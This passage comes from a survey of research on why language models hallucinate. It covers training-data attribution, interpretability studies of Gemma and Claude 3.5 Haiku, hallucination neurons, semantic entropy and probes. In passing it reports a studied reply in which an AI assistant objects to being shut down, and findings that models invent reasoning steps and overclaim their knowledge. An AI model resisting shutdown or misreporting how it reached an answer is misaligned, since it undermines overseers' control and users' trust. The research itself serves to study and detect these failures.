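The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the derivation does not strictly apply. Grosse and colleagues replace H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a constant to its diagonal (*damping*) so that it always has an inverse. With these changes, they estimate a slightly different quantity, which is how the finished model would change if it adjusted to the document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. This can differ from the result of training without the document from the start.

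To invert the matrix, they use an approximation called *EK-FAC*, which treats the layers as independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part using two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the scale in each direction, which takes another million numbers. The method covers only the layers that process each token separately and leaves out the attention weights.

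Computing the gradients of the training documents then takes the most compute. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched a sample and reused each document's gradient for many queries.

*TRAK*, a method from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a few thousand while nearly preserving the dot products between gradients. Write φ for the compressed gradient of the target, and Φ for the matrix whose rows are the compressed gradients of the training examples. The scores are

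$$\tau=\varphi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q.$$

The inverse of ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the inverse Hessian. Q is a diagonal matrix containing 1 − pᵢ for each example, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct output. Examples the model already predicts confidently therefore add little to the score. TRAK averages its terms over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then sets small scores to zero.

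### Testing the scores by retraining

Park and colleagues test attribution with the LDS, a kind of test other researchers use for sources in a prompt. They draw 100 random halves of the training set and train five models on each. For each half, they add up the scores of its examples, then measure how closely the ranking of the halves by these sums matches their ranking by the retrained models' actual outputs. A perfect match gives a rank correlation of 1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, TRAK reached 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with saved versions from only five training runs. These correlations are modest, but TRAK matched a method that needs thousands of retrained models.

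In their most informative experiment for this topic, they fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short texts that state facts. They then used each method to look for the texts behind facts the model had newly learned. They scored the methods by *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages scores of 1 when a correct text comes first, ½ when it comes second, and so on. BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, scored 0.77, while TRAK scored 0.42.

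The order reversed when Park and colleagues removed texts and retrained. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% after they removed the texts TRAK had chosen, by 10% for those BM25 had chosen, and by only 12% for those the benchmark lists as stating the facts. A model can learn a fact from texts that don't state it. It may combine two facts to reach a third, or learn from a sentence about Bulgarians that someone from Korea is "Korean". The benchmark may also contain labelling errors.

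EK-FAC doesn't require retraining a model, but this also makes its estimates harder to check. Retraining would have taken too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates on a language model with 810 million parameters by comparing them with answers to the modified question about a finished model.

### What influence functions found in large models

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In their units, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a training sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1 for the eight queries they plotted. If each sequence contributed 0.1, raising the probability of "March 12" from 1 in 365 to 1 in 50 would take about 20 sequences. But the influence was spread unevenly. In the model with 22 billion parameters,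 the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query.

Larger models drew on less literal matches. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top training sequences shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but little meaning. For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind.

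Word order mattered even in large models. A training sequence had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt. Training on the sentence "October 9 is the birthday of Orla Fenwick" might therefore do little to help a model answer the question "When is Orla Fenwick's birthday?"

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on how two models from the company Cohere answered factual and mathematical reasoning questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the model with 7 billion parameters and 30% of the time for the one with 35 billion, probably because the larger model's questions were more obscure. The answer to a mathematical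 question appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated the method, for example with code that calculates the slope of a line.

Ruis and colleagues chose the 40 factual questions for each model so that it got half of them wrong. The two percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they do not show how well the method traces hallucinations. The influence of the top documents also varied more between factual questions than between mathematical ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that whether a sample includes the documents that matter depends more on chance for factual questions. That is a serious problem for tracing a birthday that only a few documents mention.

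### Searching for matching text

Text search avoids gradients altogether and can cover the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace*, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced, searches all the training data of the open OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the data from later training stages. It works as follows:

1. Find the longest passages of the response that also occur word for word in the training data.
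2. Keep the passages that are long or contain unusual words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and rank the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the prompt and response.

The search is fast because the software has sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 comparisons. Tracing took about 4.5 seconds per response, and the responses averaged 458 tokens.

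For "Orla Fenwick's birthday is March 12", the longest match might be "birthday is March 12". OLMoTrace would return up to ten documents about people who really were born that day. In the toy example, it would return Nadia Petrov's document, which has no influence, and miss all four documents that produced the date. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

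Matches can also fall outside the part of the response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the matched tokens in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision itself, though a decision presumably has few tokens to match. Small changes in wording also prevent exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a rival method.

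Newer methods look for documents that support a response even when the wording differs. *DataDignity* (2026) trains models further on an invented encyclopedia, so the source of each fact is known, and adds decoy documents on the same topics without the key facts. A method that combines text search with the model's activations beat the best search method in most tests. For prompts disguised in ways that resemble attempts to evade safety rules, a separately trained scoring model ranked the right document in its top ten an average of 13.2 points more often than the best alternative.

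This would help an auditor check a correct answer, but no true document supports a false birthday. *HART* (Liang, 2026) traces hallucinations by locating the false passage, classifying the kind of error, retrieving evidence and linking that evidence to the error. It beat BM25 and another search method on a dataset that labels these elements. Matching such labels helps correct an answer, but it does not show that the model would have answered differently without a particular training document.

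### From documents to word associations

If a hallucination comes from many documents, a pattern across the corpus may explain it better than a list of them. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for groups of words in the prompt that tend to trigger the false words in the output. The words in a group need not be next to each other. For a trigger s and false output o, the strength of the association is

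$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in output}\mid s\text{ in input})}{P(o\text{ in output})}.$$

If "March" appears in 5% of a model's answers about birthdays, but in 20% when the question contains "Fenwick", the association between the two words is the log of the ratio, log 4, or 1.39. A hallucination occurs when the associations that favour the false answer outweigh those that favour the true one. In one example, adding that a singer never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who composed songs for the film.

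To find a trigger, Sun and colleagues create 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random words with similar ones. They start with single tokens and add one at a time, keeping the 20 most promising groups at each step. They then test whether the trigger still produces the same hallucination when other text surrounds it. When they kept half of the prompt's tokens, the hallucination returned 46.5% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best alternative. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

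Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could also measure what share of the documents containing a trigger also contain the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger reproduced the hallucination. In the toy example, the method would ideally return "Fenwick" as the trigger for "March" and "Orla" as the trigger for "12". "March" would appear in 2 of the 10 documents that contain "Fenwick", and "12" in 2 of the 20 that contain "Orla".

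The correlation is good evidence that hallucinations often follow patterns in the corpus, but Sun and colleagues did not test this by changing the corpus and retraining the model. Two words can occur in the same document for unrelated reasons. For example, "Fenwick" and "March" would often appear together if a Mr Fenwick edited a newsletter that lists its issues by month. Some hallucinations may have no strong trigger. Sun and colleagues expect this for very rare facts, where the associations with the true and false answers are equally weak and the random draw largely decides between them.

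### Why hallucinations are hard to trace

The most important document may be one that the training data lacks, such as Orla Fenwick's obituary, and a ranking of existing documents cannot include it. The influence formula can estimate the effect of adding a document, so an analyst could write "Orla Fenwick was born on October 9" and calculate its influence. But the analyst has to know the true date first, and adding the document may not help much. In the toy model, it reduces the probability of "March 12" only from 0.020 to 0.017, because the model can't store a full name.

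The target also changes with each sample. If the next run gives "June 3", the toy model's sources are Fenwicks born in June and Orlas born on the 3rd, and an analysis of "March 12" is almost no help in finding them. If the target is instead whether the model gives any date at all, the influential documents might be general examples of answering questions, unrelated to the name Fenwick.

Retraining without one weak source does not reliably show that source's effect, because the result also depends on the random seed. Park and colleagues point out that the training data cannot explain differences between seeds. Suppose the log-probability of "March 12" varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing a document changes it by 0.05. To estimate that change with a standard error of 0.025, half its size, an analyst would need to train 288 models with the document and 288 without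 it.

Later training is another possible cause, since it can affect whether a model guesses or abstains. Grosse and colleagues traced only pretraining data, so their results concern how a response became available to the model, not why the final assistant produced it. Ruis and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning data, although they used fine-tuned models to generate the answers.

Most people cannot trace a frontier model's hallucinations to training documents, because the developer keeps the training data private. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, notes that a model may have learned from proprietary sources that a tracing method cannot cite. Gradient-based methods also need the model's weights.

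### What a successful trace would justify

If an influential document gives the wrong date, and retraining without it removes the error, the developer has a good reason to correct the document. In the toy example, all four sources are true, so there is nothing in them to correct. Deleting the two March Fenwicks would remove correct information about them, and the model would give Orla Fenwick a birthday in another month. On the related question of choosing training data, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the documents that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones to train it on next, and describes explanation as attribution's distinctive use.

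Crediting publishers for stating a fact requires a search for documents that support it, while paying them for improving the model requires an estimate of how much worse the model would be without their documents. The experiment with mT5-small suggests that the credit and the payment could go to different publishers.

Without a retraining test, a high influence score, a matching passage or a strong word association supports only a hypothesis about where "March 12" came from. An analyst can sometimes test the hypothesis with less compute by fine-tuning a small open model with and without the suspected documents. Ruis and colleagues checked their influence scores similarly. When they removed highly ranked documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

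## What happens inside a model when it hallucinates

Training documents can suggest where "March 12" came from, but they don't show how the finished model gets from a question about Orla Fenwick to a date. Researchers who can read a model's internal activations can study that computation directly. Some want to *detect* hallucinations, which means telling false answers from true ones while the model is running, and a method can do this very well without explaining any of them. Others want to *explain* hallucinations, which means finding the part of the computation that produced the false answer and showing that changing that part changes the answer.

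### How researchers find and test a feature

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, its *activation vector*. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to approximate each vector x as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …. Each direction d is an *internal feature*, and its coefficient a measures how active the feature is. Training penalises the number of active features, so most coefficients are zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "unfamiliar name". To test the label, they *steer* the model by adding a multiple of d to the activation vector while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

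### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Google's open model Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They scored each feature by the difference between the shares of known and unknown names that activated it. For example, a feature that is active for 90% of unknown films and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for films. They kept the features that scored well on all four kinds of name.

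The best features were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before its training as an assistant, but the same directions also affected the chat version. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction, it declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but the model made up an answer when they added the known-name direction.

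Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation vector it changed.

The features affect recall as well as refusal. Some attention heads in later layers fetch facts about a name by attending to its last token, and they attend to it more when the name is known. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names.

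### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced more of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They drew *attribution graphs*, which map how features influence one another while a model processes one prompt. To do this, they trained a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the layers that process each token separately but uses 30 million more readable features. They kept the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. The influence of a source feature s on a target t is then a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives as

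$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here a is the activity of the source, and w is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. Additional nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The graphs suggest the following steps:

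1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features about that person. These activate "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" promotes the names of sports. The model names one if this outweighs what is left of the "can't answer" group.

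The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active here too, but more weakly than in that prompt. The table illustrates the three cases with invented numbers. A feature's activity cannot fall below zero, and the model answers if the promotion of an answer exceeds the activity of the "can't answer" group.

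| Name | From the chat format | From an unfamiliar name | From "known answer" features | "Can't answer" activity | Promotion of an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 2 | "Basketball" |
| Andrej Karpathy | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Names a paper he did not write |

If an analyst set the −2 in the last row to zero, the "can't answer" activity would rise to 3 and the model would decline. Lindsey and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on Haiku, which refused when they inhibited Karpathy's "known answer" features strongly enough. When they instead activated those features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

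Other interventions support this account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes cover a small fraction of what the model does. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a familiar name can switch off a refusal in Haiku. But the published cases are ones where the method worked, so we can't tell from them what share of Haiku's hallucinations arise this way.

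### Other models and other routes to a wrong answer

Declining may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question named a year. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. Kazei had written many of the recent questions to provoke refusals, so the count exaggerates the contrast, but refusal in this model looks more like a response to a date than a check on whether the model has the relevant information.

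Kazei also found a direction that controls refusal in Qwen. Shifting the model's activations in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact, so the direction seems to affect whether the model attempts an answer but not which facts it can recall. No single feature represented making things up. Kazei concludes that when Qwen hallucinates, it lacks the fact and attempts an answer by default.

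A model's tendency to decline questions has a large effect on how often it hallucinates. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The remaining responses were refusals, about 31% for Llama and 3% for Gemma.

A suppressed refusal explains why a model answers at all, but not why it gives a particular wrong answer. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes how associations compete. In one example, the prompt describes an entrepreneur named Elon Ganor, but attributes such as "founded multiple tech companies" activate associations with Elon Musk. These associations grow stronger from layer to layer, until "Musk" is far more probable than "Ganor". This resembles knowledge overshadowing, as when Tom Fenwick's birthday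 displaces Orla's.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models chose between two scientists and hallucinated less when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. With one GPT setting, the rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others, so fame alone does not predict such errors. The paper attributes them to associations between a scientist and a specific institution, award or field. The result is compatible with the Karpathy case, because a very famous name also comes with many known facts. The riskiest names may be those that appear often enough in the training data for the model to recognise them but too rarely for it to have learned the details.

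### Neurons that predict hallucinations

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for *neurons*, the basic units of a network, that are unusually active during hallucinations. They studied six open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA ten times each at temperature 1, then kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. They measured a neuron's contribution at a token as the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the whole layer's output. For example, a neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 has a contribution of 0.02.

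They then trained a classifier on the contributions, with the same kind of penalty that ContextCite uses to set most weights to zero. Less than 0.1% of the neurons received a positive weight, and these are the *H-neurons*. Gemma-3-4B has about 35 of them among the 348,160 neurons in these layers. The table compares classifiers that use the H-neurons with classifiers that use the same number of random neurons. Random guessing would score 50%.

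| Model | Trivia: H-neurons (random) | Biomedicine: H-neurons (random) | Made-up entities: H-neurons (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B on made-up entities is worse than chance, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' description of the performance as robust across all of these settings. Random neurons also scored above 50% in almost every test, and reached 80.9% for Mistral-7B on made-up entities, so the information is not confined to the H-neurons.

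To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and carry out harmful instructions. In some models, though, the effect rose and fell irregularly as the factor increased. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. If so, hallucination would be a side effect of this more general tendency.

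The same classifiers also worked better than chance on the base models, before instruction tuning. Gao and colleagues take this as support for the statistical theory that hallucination begins in pretraining. The result shows that the signal existed before instruction tuning, but it doesn't establish that pretraining caused the hallucinations.

### Why prediction is not explanation

Suppose a neuron is active whenever a model writes about obscure people. Models often get facts about obscure people wrong, so the neuron would predict errors well. But with the neuron switched off, the model might still invent all the same birthdays.

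In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, and were again able to predict hallucinations. They measured prediction with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Gemma's was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches.

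But the neurons were not unique. Of the 22 that the method selected for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons it left out. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the method often selected different neurons. A classifier with another kind of penalty ranked at most a quarter of the original neurons among its top neurons. Income and the debt-to-income ratio posed the same problem in the credit example.

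Cavus and colleagues claim more than their intervention results support. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, which they count as confirmation of a causal effect. But suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons were selected. Suppressing hallucination neurons might also be expected to raise accuracy. It could have fallen because the model declined to answer more often, since refusals were graded as wrong, but the reported accuracy does not separate refusals from false answers.

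Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron classifiers on six kinds of task, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test tasks matched, and 0.563 when they didn't. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. But their tasks included labelling the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a mistake is an ordinary misclassification. Transfer can be much better between two sets of open questions. A classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions.

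Features from sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual features to specific kinds of error, such as substituting one number or name for another. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) audited such features on multiple-choice questions by steering them at three strengths. The effect grew steadily with strength in 51.8% of cases for features selected in the audit and 46.6% for random active features, so selection made little difference to how consistently the features influenced the answer.

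### Semantic entropy

Models give false answers only slightly lower probabilities than correct ones. In Kazei's test of Qwen, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Qwen confidently named the wrong actor.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures disagreement between whole answers instead. An analyst samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. If a group c contains a share p(c) of the answers, the semantic entropy is

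$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

Suppose that, of ten answers about Orla Fenwick, two give March 12 in different words, seven each give a different other date, and one is "I don't know". That makes nine groups, one with a share of 0.2 and eight with a share of 0.1. The entropy is −0.2 log 0.2 − 8 × 0.1 log 0.1, or 2.16. The maximum for ten answers is log 10, or 2.30.

| Ten sampled answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
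|---|---|---|
| Orla's birthday: eight dates and one refusal | 9 | 2.16 |
| A well-known person's correct birthday in ten wordings | 1 | 0 |
| Tom Fenwick's birthday, given as Orla's ten times | 1 | 0 |

Grouping answers by meaning separates the first two rows. If an analyst compared the exact texts, ten different wordings of one correct date would look as uncertain as ten different dates. The method can miss errors like the one in the last row, because entropy measures how much the answers vary, and a model that has learned a false association repeats the same error. If the model gives Tom's birthday 95% of the time, all ten samples agree in about 60% of tests.

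The rule for grouping answers also matters. A strict rule groups two answers only if each implies the other. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not vice versa, so a strict rule would count these two birthplaces for Richard Feynman as a disagreement even though both are correct.

Kalai and colleagues' consistency check on four commercial models used the same idea with two answers instead of ten. It detected many wrong answers, but a large share were consistent enough to pass. High entropy also doesn't show where any of the dates came from.

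### Reading truth from activations

Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one. A *probe* needs only a single run. It is a small classifier that takes an activation vector h and estimates the probability that the answer will be correct:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}.$$

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant c to questions whose answers they have already graded. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy, and Vaddi and Vaddi report that these probes detect hallucinations about as well as the full method. Such a probe is unlikely to catch consistent errors, since semantic entropy misses them.

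Some features work as probes without further training. In a 2-billion-parameter chat version of the original Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found one that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and its activity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

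A probe can also predict errors from the question alone. If a model can't answer most questions that mention 2026, a probe can predict its errors by detecting the year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only the question's text and category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers beat the best of these classifiers by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the advantage was 21 to 25 points.

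Whether a probe transferred between datasets also depended on the model. When Kazei trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the Llama probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, which Kazei suggests may explain the difference. The Qwen and Gemma reports describe no similar training. A comparison of three models from different companies can't confirm this explanation, but it does rule out a general claim that small models carry a signal for truth that transfers between datasets.

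Longer answers may weaken these signals. Vaddi and Vaddi cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which standard hallucination detectors did worse when models reasoned step by step before answering.

### How one token commits the rest

Gao and colleagues list *snowballing*, in which small deviations grow into hallucinations, among the causes that earlier researchers identified.

Suppose a model has written "Orla Fenwick was born on". The next words will almost certainly be a date, so a refusal is now very unlikely, even if it had a reasonable chance at the first token. The decoder draws "March 12", which had a probability of 0.02 at the start. The model continues with "which makes her a Pisces", and "Pisces" has a probability of 0.95 because it is the right star sign for that date. Before the date appeared, its probability would have been about one in twelve. If the decoder had drawn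 "June 3", the model would have written "Gemini" with the same apparent confidence. In this toy example, her real birthday is October 9, which makes her a Libra, so one draw has produced two false statements.

The second statement needs a different explanation from the first. A fixed-output score would trace "Pisces" to "March 12", which is also in the answer. An analyst who measures uncertainty only at "Pisces" would find almost none, and resampling from that point would give the same sign nearly every time. The analyst has to go back to before the date. The wrong answer about Mia Sara in Bigelow and colleagues' study had a similar turning point.

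However, the first words of an answer do not always determine how it continues. Kazei took questions Qwen had got wrong and forced it to begin its answers with the start of a refusal, typically "As". Only about a third of these answers ended as refusals, and in the rest the model went back to supplying an answer. "As" can begin "As an AI, I don't know" but also "As of 2025, the winner was". Steering the activations towards refusal changed the first token almost every time, but again only about a third of the answers ended as refusals. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of its refusals under a very strong push and 30% to 40% under a milder one. A token constrains the rest of the answer more when fewer continuations fit it, and far fewer fit "born on" than "As".

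### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers use the term *object hallucination* when a vision-language model describes something that is absent from a photograph. Suppose a photograph shows a plate and a knife, and the model writes "a plate with a knife and fork". It may have added the fork because the words "knife" and "fork" often appear together, or it may have misidentified the knife's shadow as a fork.

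An analyst can distinguish between these two explanations by scoring the recorded caption with the real photograph and with a blank one. The table gives two possible results.

| Probability of "fork" after "a plate with a knife and" | Blank image | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Language expectation | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Misread image | 0.05 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the words alone made "fork" likely, and the photograph didn't lower that probability enough. In the second, something in the photograph raised the probability, and hiding one region at a time could show which part was responsible. BakLLaVA's failure to judge single captions gives some reason to expect the first case, but the evidence is indirect because it concerns matching captions rather than objects that a model adds to its own descriptions.

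Attribution graphs can trace the computation inside such models. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers from Gemma 3-4B, as labeled by GPT-5. It measures the shape of each graph, including the average path length, the number of layers the paths cross, the distance they span between tokens, and how evenly activity is spread across features. The two groups differed on average, which could help detect hallucinations, but we can't tell from a path's length whether it carried evidence from the photograph or an expectation from the word "knife".

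*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also keeps the attention patterns fixed while it calculates influences. If the error arose because an attention head attended to the word "knife" instead of the empty part of the table, the graph would not explain why it did so.

*Activation patching* can test individual layers and heads. Ferrando and colleagues used it to find the heads that fetch facts about songs. They copied a head's output from a run with a known song into a run with an unknown one, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs' answers this removed. An analyst could do the same with two versions of the photograph, one with a fork and one without. If copying a head's output between the runs changes the probability of "fork", that head carries visual evidence about the fork. If such heads respond correctly when the fork is absent but the model still writes "fork",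 the analyst should look at later layers, where the language expectation may outweigh the visual evidence.

### What a full explanation would need

Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy has the most detailed internal explanation of any hallucination discussed here, so it is a fair test of how much researchers can explain. The explanation covers why Haiku didn't refuse to answer. A stronger version would use interventions no larger than the features' natural activity, and would predict new cases. If the explanation is right, an analyst should be able to measure the "known answer" activity for several hundred researchers' names and predict which ones will lead Haiku to name papers they didn't write. Ferrando and colleagues ran tests on that scale, but they used small models and measured refusals.

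The account explains much less about why the model named this particular paper. Lindsey and colleagues consider the title a reasonable guess, since the paper is famous and Karpathy works in the same field, but many other titles would fit that description. A full explanation would identify the associations that favoured this title over a specific alternative, and show that weakening them changes the answer. It would also give the title's probability, since the model might have named a different paper on another run.

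To test whether the model could have given a correct title, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes asking the same question in other words. If some wording brings out the right answer, the model has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently, and the paper calls the error a *semantic illusion*. If none does, the knowledge is absent or out of reach, and the error is a *confabulation*. A semantic illusion may need only a better prompt, while a confabulation probably needs an outside source or retraining. The test can miss knowledge if nobody tries the right wording, and it can count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a birthday question is reworded 100 times, a model that guesses at random has about a 24% chance of being right at least once.

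Asking the model why it answered would not settle what happened inside it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew names about which it had no correct facts, it leaned towards "yes". Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku invented an intermediate step in a calculation to reach an answer it had already been given.

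## Explanations written by a model

A user who doubts that Orla Fenwick was born on March 12 can ask the model how it arrived at the date. Most classifiers can't respond to such a question, but a language model will usually produce a fluent reply. It samples the reply token by token, just as it did the date, so the explanation can vary between runs and can itself be a hallucination.

Suppose the model's explanation attributes the answer to a parish newsletter with probability 0.4, to an online biography with probability 0.3, and to guessing with probability 0.3. Two users who ask the question will get the same kind of explanation only 34% of the time. If neither source exists, 70% of the explanations are false. The model also lacks part of the true explanation, because the random number that selected "March" over "June" was never in its input.

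An analyst can check whether such an explanation depends on how the model produced the date or only on the text of the conversation. Before asking for the explanation, the analyst replaces "March 12" in the conversation with "June 3". If the model then gives an equally specific source for "June 3", a date it didn't generate, its explanation of "March 12" deserves little trust.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

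Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with its computation. They used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum as near 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Combining them gave 95.

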